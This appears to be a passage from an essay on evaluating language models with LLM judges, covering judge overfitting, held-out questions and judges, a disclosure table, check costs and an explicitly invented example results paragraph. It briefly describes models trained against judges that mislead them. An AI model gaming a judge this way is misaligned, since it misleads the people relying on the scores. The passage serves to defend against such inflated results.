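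*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the clearest rule about questions. The Network's members are institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The paper allows evaluators to tune prompts, even with an automatic optimiser, but only "using data that is distinct from the set used to report final results". It calls breaking this rule "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work. It also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded.

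The Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. For a benchmark of 500 questions, that leaves 100 to 150 for the test. A win rate near 50% on 125 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points, which is larger than many of the gains developers report. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. Elganayni and colleagues roughly reversed the suggested split in their law-exam study, keeping most of the questions for the final test.

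The Network recommends comparing judges' verdicts with human ones on a representative sample, and suggests using several judges. It doesn't address whether the judge that guided the tuning may also score the final result. Its principle of always using the same graders for the outputs being compared could even encourage this. A developer can follow that principle and still avoid the problem by having a held-out judge score the answers from both the old prompt and the new one. The gap is understandable, since the Network wrote its guidance for outside evaluators who measure a model's capabilities, not for authors who choose training data.

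The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices, in January 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists sections on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and endorses its suggestion that evaluators release transcripts. Both practices would help with judge overfitting, because anyone with the stored answers can rescore them with another judge. NIST's list of updates did not include a final version in early December 2026.

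In a separate publication, AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on similar questions. Developers usually care about the second, which they can't estimate fairly from the questions they used for selection.

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors in its paper checklist whether they have described their data splits and settings and how they chose them. A full answer would reveal that a judge chose the training data, but authors may not think of the judge as a setting. The team behind Tülu 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, went further and divided its benchmarks into a development suite for guiding decisions and an unseen suite for the final test. Because the two suites contain different benchmarks, the final test can catch a method that suits only one style of question. It catches overfitting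 to the judge only where the unseen benchmarks use a different judge or none.

Several projects offer standard formats for recording evaluations. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) has fields for who ran a test and with which settings, and can store every prompt, answer and score. *JudgeArena* (2026) is software that saves the judge's settings with each judged run, along with hashes of the judge's prompt and the question set. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes, so two teams can compare hashes to check whether they ran the same test.

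A record like this identifies the final judge. The reader also needs a sentence such as "Judge A chose the prompt and scored the final result."

A longer form may not help, because developers leave much of the existing ones blank. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 50,000 public results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, usually the temperature (which controls randomness) or the maximum answer length. In 180 cases, the developer and an outside party had both reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. The outside parties had filled in 16.6% of these basic fields on average, and the developers had filled in none. Some of the data came from leaderboards, so a setting could be in a paper but missing from the database. Reuel and colleagues also note that developers have not widely adopted documentation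 they must fill in by hand.

### A minimum disclosure

A paper could report the nine items below in half a page. "Measured" means that at least one study has observed the effect, and "argument" means that the support for the item is reasoning or calculation.

| What to report | Error it exposes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Selection judge and exact version | A final judge that is the same model or a close relative | Measured: judges favoured models trained on their own answers |
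| Judge prompt and settings | A result that depends on the wording of the judge's instructions | Measured: a stricter prompt cut one judge's success rate from 82% to 59% |
| Number of candidates tried | The winner's curse | Argument, from probability theory |
| Questions used in selection | An apparent gain inflated by a small sample | Measured: large losses with 16 questions, small ones with 256 |
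| Random-selection control | Credit for a gain that any similar data would give | Measured: random pairs gave 5.6 points of a 12.1-point gain |
| Gain on untouched final questions | Item overfitting | Measured: half of a research agent's gain survived |
| Gain under a judge from another family | Judge overfitting | Measured when training against a judge, uncertain for prompts |
| Human audit, with its size and result | Shared judge bias | Mostly argument |
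| Test with known answers | Lost knowledge or accuracy | Measured: one model gained 23 points on Arena-Hard and lost world knowledge |

A paper should report more than a model's name to identify its judge. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, define a judge as a combination of six parts: the model's weights, the template that formats its input, the grading instructions, the sampling settings, the program that extracts the verdict, and the software that runs the model, so changing any of them makes a new judge. In their test on 102 pairs of answers, Qwen2.5-32B picked the answer labelled as better 82% of the time with neutral instructions and 59% with strict ones. A second judge's rate fell only from 87% to 79%, so the size of the effect varies.

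A paper should print the whole judge prompt, because scores also depend on whether the judge rates several criteria together or one at a time. Feuer and colleagues found in 2025 that this choice changed Arena-Hard scores considerably but did not change the ranking of models.

*Deep Academic Survey* (2026), a paper on writing literature reviews automatically, is a good example of disclosure. It identifies its main judge as a particular build of Qwen3.5 with a temperature of 0.2, and its second judge as Kimi K2.6, from another company, with a temperature of 0.6. It also reports that the program retries when a judge fails to respond and never records a failed request as a score. How a program handles these failures could affect a gain if the judge fails more often on long answers and the new prompt makes answers longer.

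The number of candidates should include those the developer abandoned early. If she tried 12 prompts by hand before an optimiser tried 40 more, the number is 52. Readers can't calculate the exaggeration from this number alone, but they can see how much searching led to the result.

The human audit has the least direct evidence behind it, even though it is the only item aimed at bias the judges share. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who read the outputs of the model that had misled two judges. But this was not a blind comparison, and the model's training was far more intense than a search through a few prompts. The main reason to audit an ordinary prompt search is that judges' preferences are known to differ from people's.

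### What would the checks cost?

Suppose a developer compares 20 new system prompts with her old one on 500 questions and has the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders. In 2024, Li and colleagues paid about $20 for 1,000 judgments of this kind, or 2 cents each. This is a rough guide, because prices differ widely between judges and a judge that reasons at length before its verdict costs more. Feng and colleagues recorded 10.4 minutes per comparison for people, which would cost about $3.50 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour.

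| Step | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search through 20 prompts | 20,000 judge calls | $400 |
| Winner on 500 fresh questions, same judge | 1,000 judge calls | $20 |
| The same answers, held-out judge | 1,000 judge calls | $20 |
| Second selection with the held-out judge, then both judges on its winner | 22,000 judge calls | $440 |
| Human audit | 320 comparisons, about 55 hours | $1,100 |

These figures don't include generating the answers. The second selection can reuse the answers from the first because only the judge changes.

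The two checks on fresh questions add $40 to a $400 search. Even if judge calls cost ten times as much, the checks would cost $400, well below the price of the audit. A human comparison costs about as much as 170 judge calls, which explains why developers skip it.

The random-selection control needs no extra runs here because the developer wrote all 20 prompts in advance and has already scored them. Their average gain is the expected gain from a random pick. With an optimiser, the control would require a second search, and with training data it would require another training run for each random draw. For a large model, those runs could easily take more compute than everything in the table.

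### Objections

Small groups may not be able to afford all of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science acknowledges this, but leaves open which steps evaluators with few resources should put first. For judge-selected data, it is reasonable to start with the details of the judge, the candidates and the questions, since reporting them costs nothing. Fresh questions come next, because the evidence for item overfitting is strong and the check is cheap. A second judge can then score the same answers. A group that can pay for only 50 human comparisons should still report them with their confidence interval. If the sample is too small to detect a difference, the group should not present the result as evidence that people see none.

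A second objection is that no language model is clearly independent of another. Some researchers go further and would not use models as judges at all. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2025) gives that advice for tests in the style of TREC, a long-running series of search system evaluations in which assessors decide which documents are relevant to a query.

The objection is correct, but the paper should still include the second judge and describe it accurately. It should name any known link between the judges, such as a shared developer or training data that one of them generated, and state that a surviving gain may include bias they share. Testing with even a closely related judge is useful because, for $20, the developer may learn that the gain disappears.

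Once reviewers expect held-out judges, those judges can also become targets, as AlpacaEval did. This could happen even if every team is honest. If 40 teams each test a change that does nothing, and such a change has a 2.5% chance of passing the check, one team on average will pass by luck, and a journal that publishes only gains that pass would publish that team's result.

Authors can reduce the problem by fixing the final prompt before they choose the held-out judge, perhaps by drawing it at random from a list. They should also publish gains that did not survive. If they registered the plan in advance, readers could confirm that the check came last, but few evaluators do this. In Reuel and colleagues' database, the field for a link to such a plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

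The last common objection is that companies withdraw judge models, as OpenAI did with the original judge for Arena-Hard. A judge can also change while keeping its name. Usami and colleagues point out that a hosted model's name doesn't verify which weights are running. Authors can't prevent either problem, but they can publish every answer and verdict so that others can rescore the answers with later judges. They can also use a model with downloadable weights as one of the two judges. If the judge has to be hosted, periodically rescoring a fixed set of old answers would reveal a change in its behaviour.

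### Who could keep questions or judges private?

A developer can't tune a prompt directly to questions she has never seen or a judge she can't query. Someone else, such as a government institute, a conference or the maintainers of a benchmark, has to hold the questions and the judge.

In July, NIST (2026) began a service of this kind called AI Technology Evaluation. Data providers submit unpublished datasets with a task, model providers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The service started with three tests and results from one model, and will at first accept very few others. PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* that the first tests are for models that handle images as well as text. The service is therefore not yet suited to checking a chatbot's system prompt.

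NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also uses private tests. According to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), the center included a held-out programming benchmark when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found that the model did better on the evaluations DeepSeek reported than on the center's. The two sets used different benchmarks, so this difference doesn't measure overfitting.

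Keeping the test and judge secret has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check for wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions or a judge that rewards length. A private judge may well share the biases of public ones, so a developer could fit its preferences without querying it. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, testing it reveals the questions to that developer. Whoever holds the test also gains influence over which models look good, which is a particular concern if the holder develops models itself. Each score the holder returns also gives developers some information about the hidden test, so it has to limit submissions or feedback.

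Some of these problems have partial solutions. The holder could publish a hash of the judge prompt and the questions before the test, then release the full text afterwards. Anyone could then confirm that nothing had changed and look for errors. The released questions could no longer serve as a private test, so the holder would need a steady supply of new ones. For most papers, it is more practical to ask a colleague outside the project to keep a few hundred questions until the authors have finished choosing.

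### An example of a results paragraph

The following paragraph reports an invented study with the same design as the one in the cost table.

> We compared 20 new system prompts with our old one on 500 development questions and kept the prompt that judge A preferred most often. Gains are percentage points above an even split, and a tie counts as half a win. **The apparent gain was 11.0 points, and the gain with human raters on fresh questions was 3.1 points** (95% interval −1.1 to 7.4). The surviving share under human raters was 28% (−10% to 77%, by Fieller's method). On 500 fresh questions, the gain was 8.4 points under judge A (4.1 to 12.7) and 5.8 points under judge B, from another company (1.4 to 10.2). Choosing one of the 20 prompts at random would have gained an average of 2.0 points on the development questions. On 320 of the fresh questions, human raters who did not know which prompt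 had produced which answer preferred the new prompt 106 times and the old one 86 times, and called 128 ties. On 1,000 questions with known answers, accuracy was 71.4% with the old prompt and 71.0% with the new one, a difference that could be chance. The new prompt did better than the old one under both judges, but we have not shown that people prefer it. The appendix contains both judge prompts, the exact model versions and all the answers.
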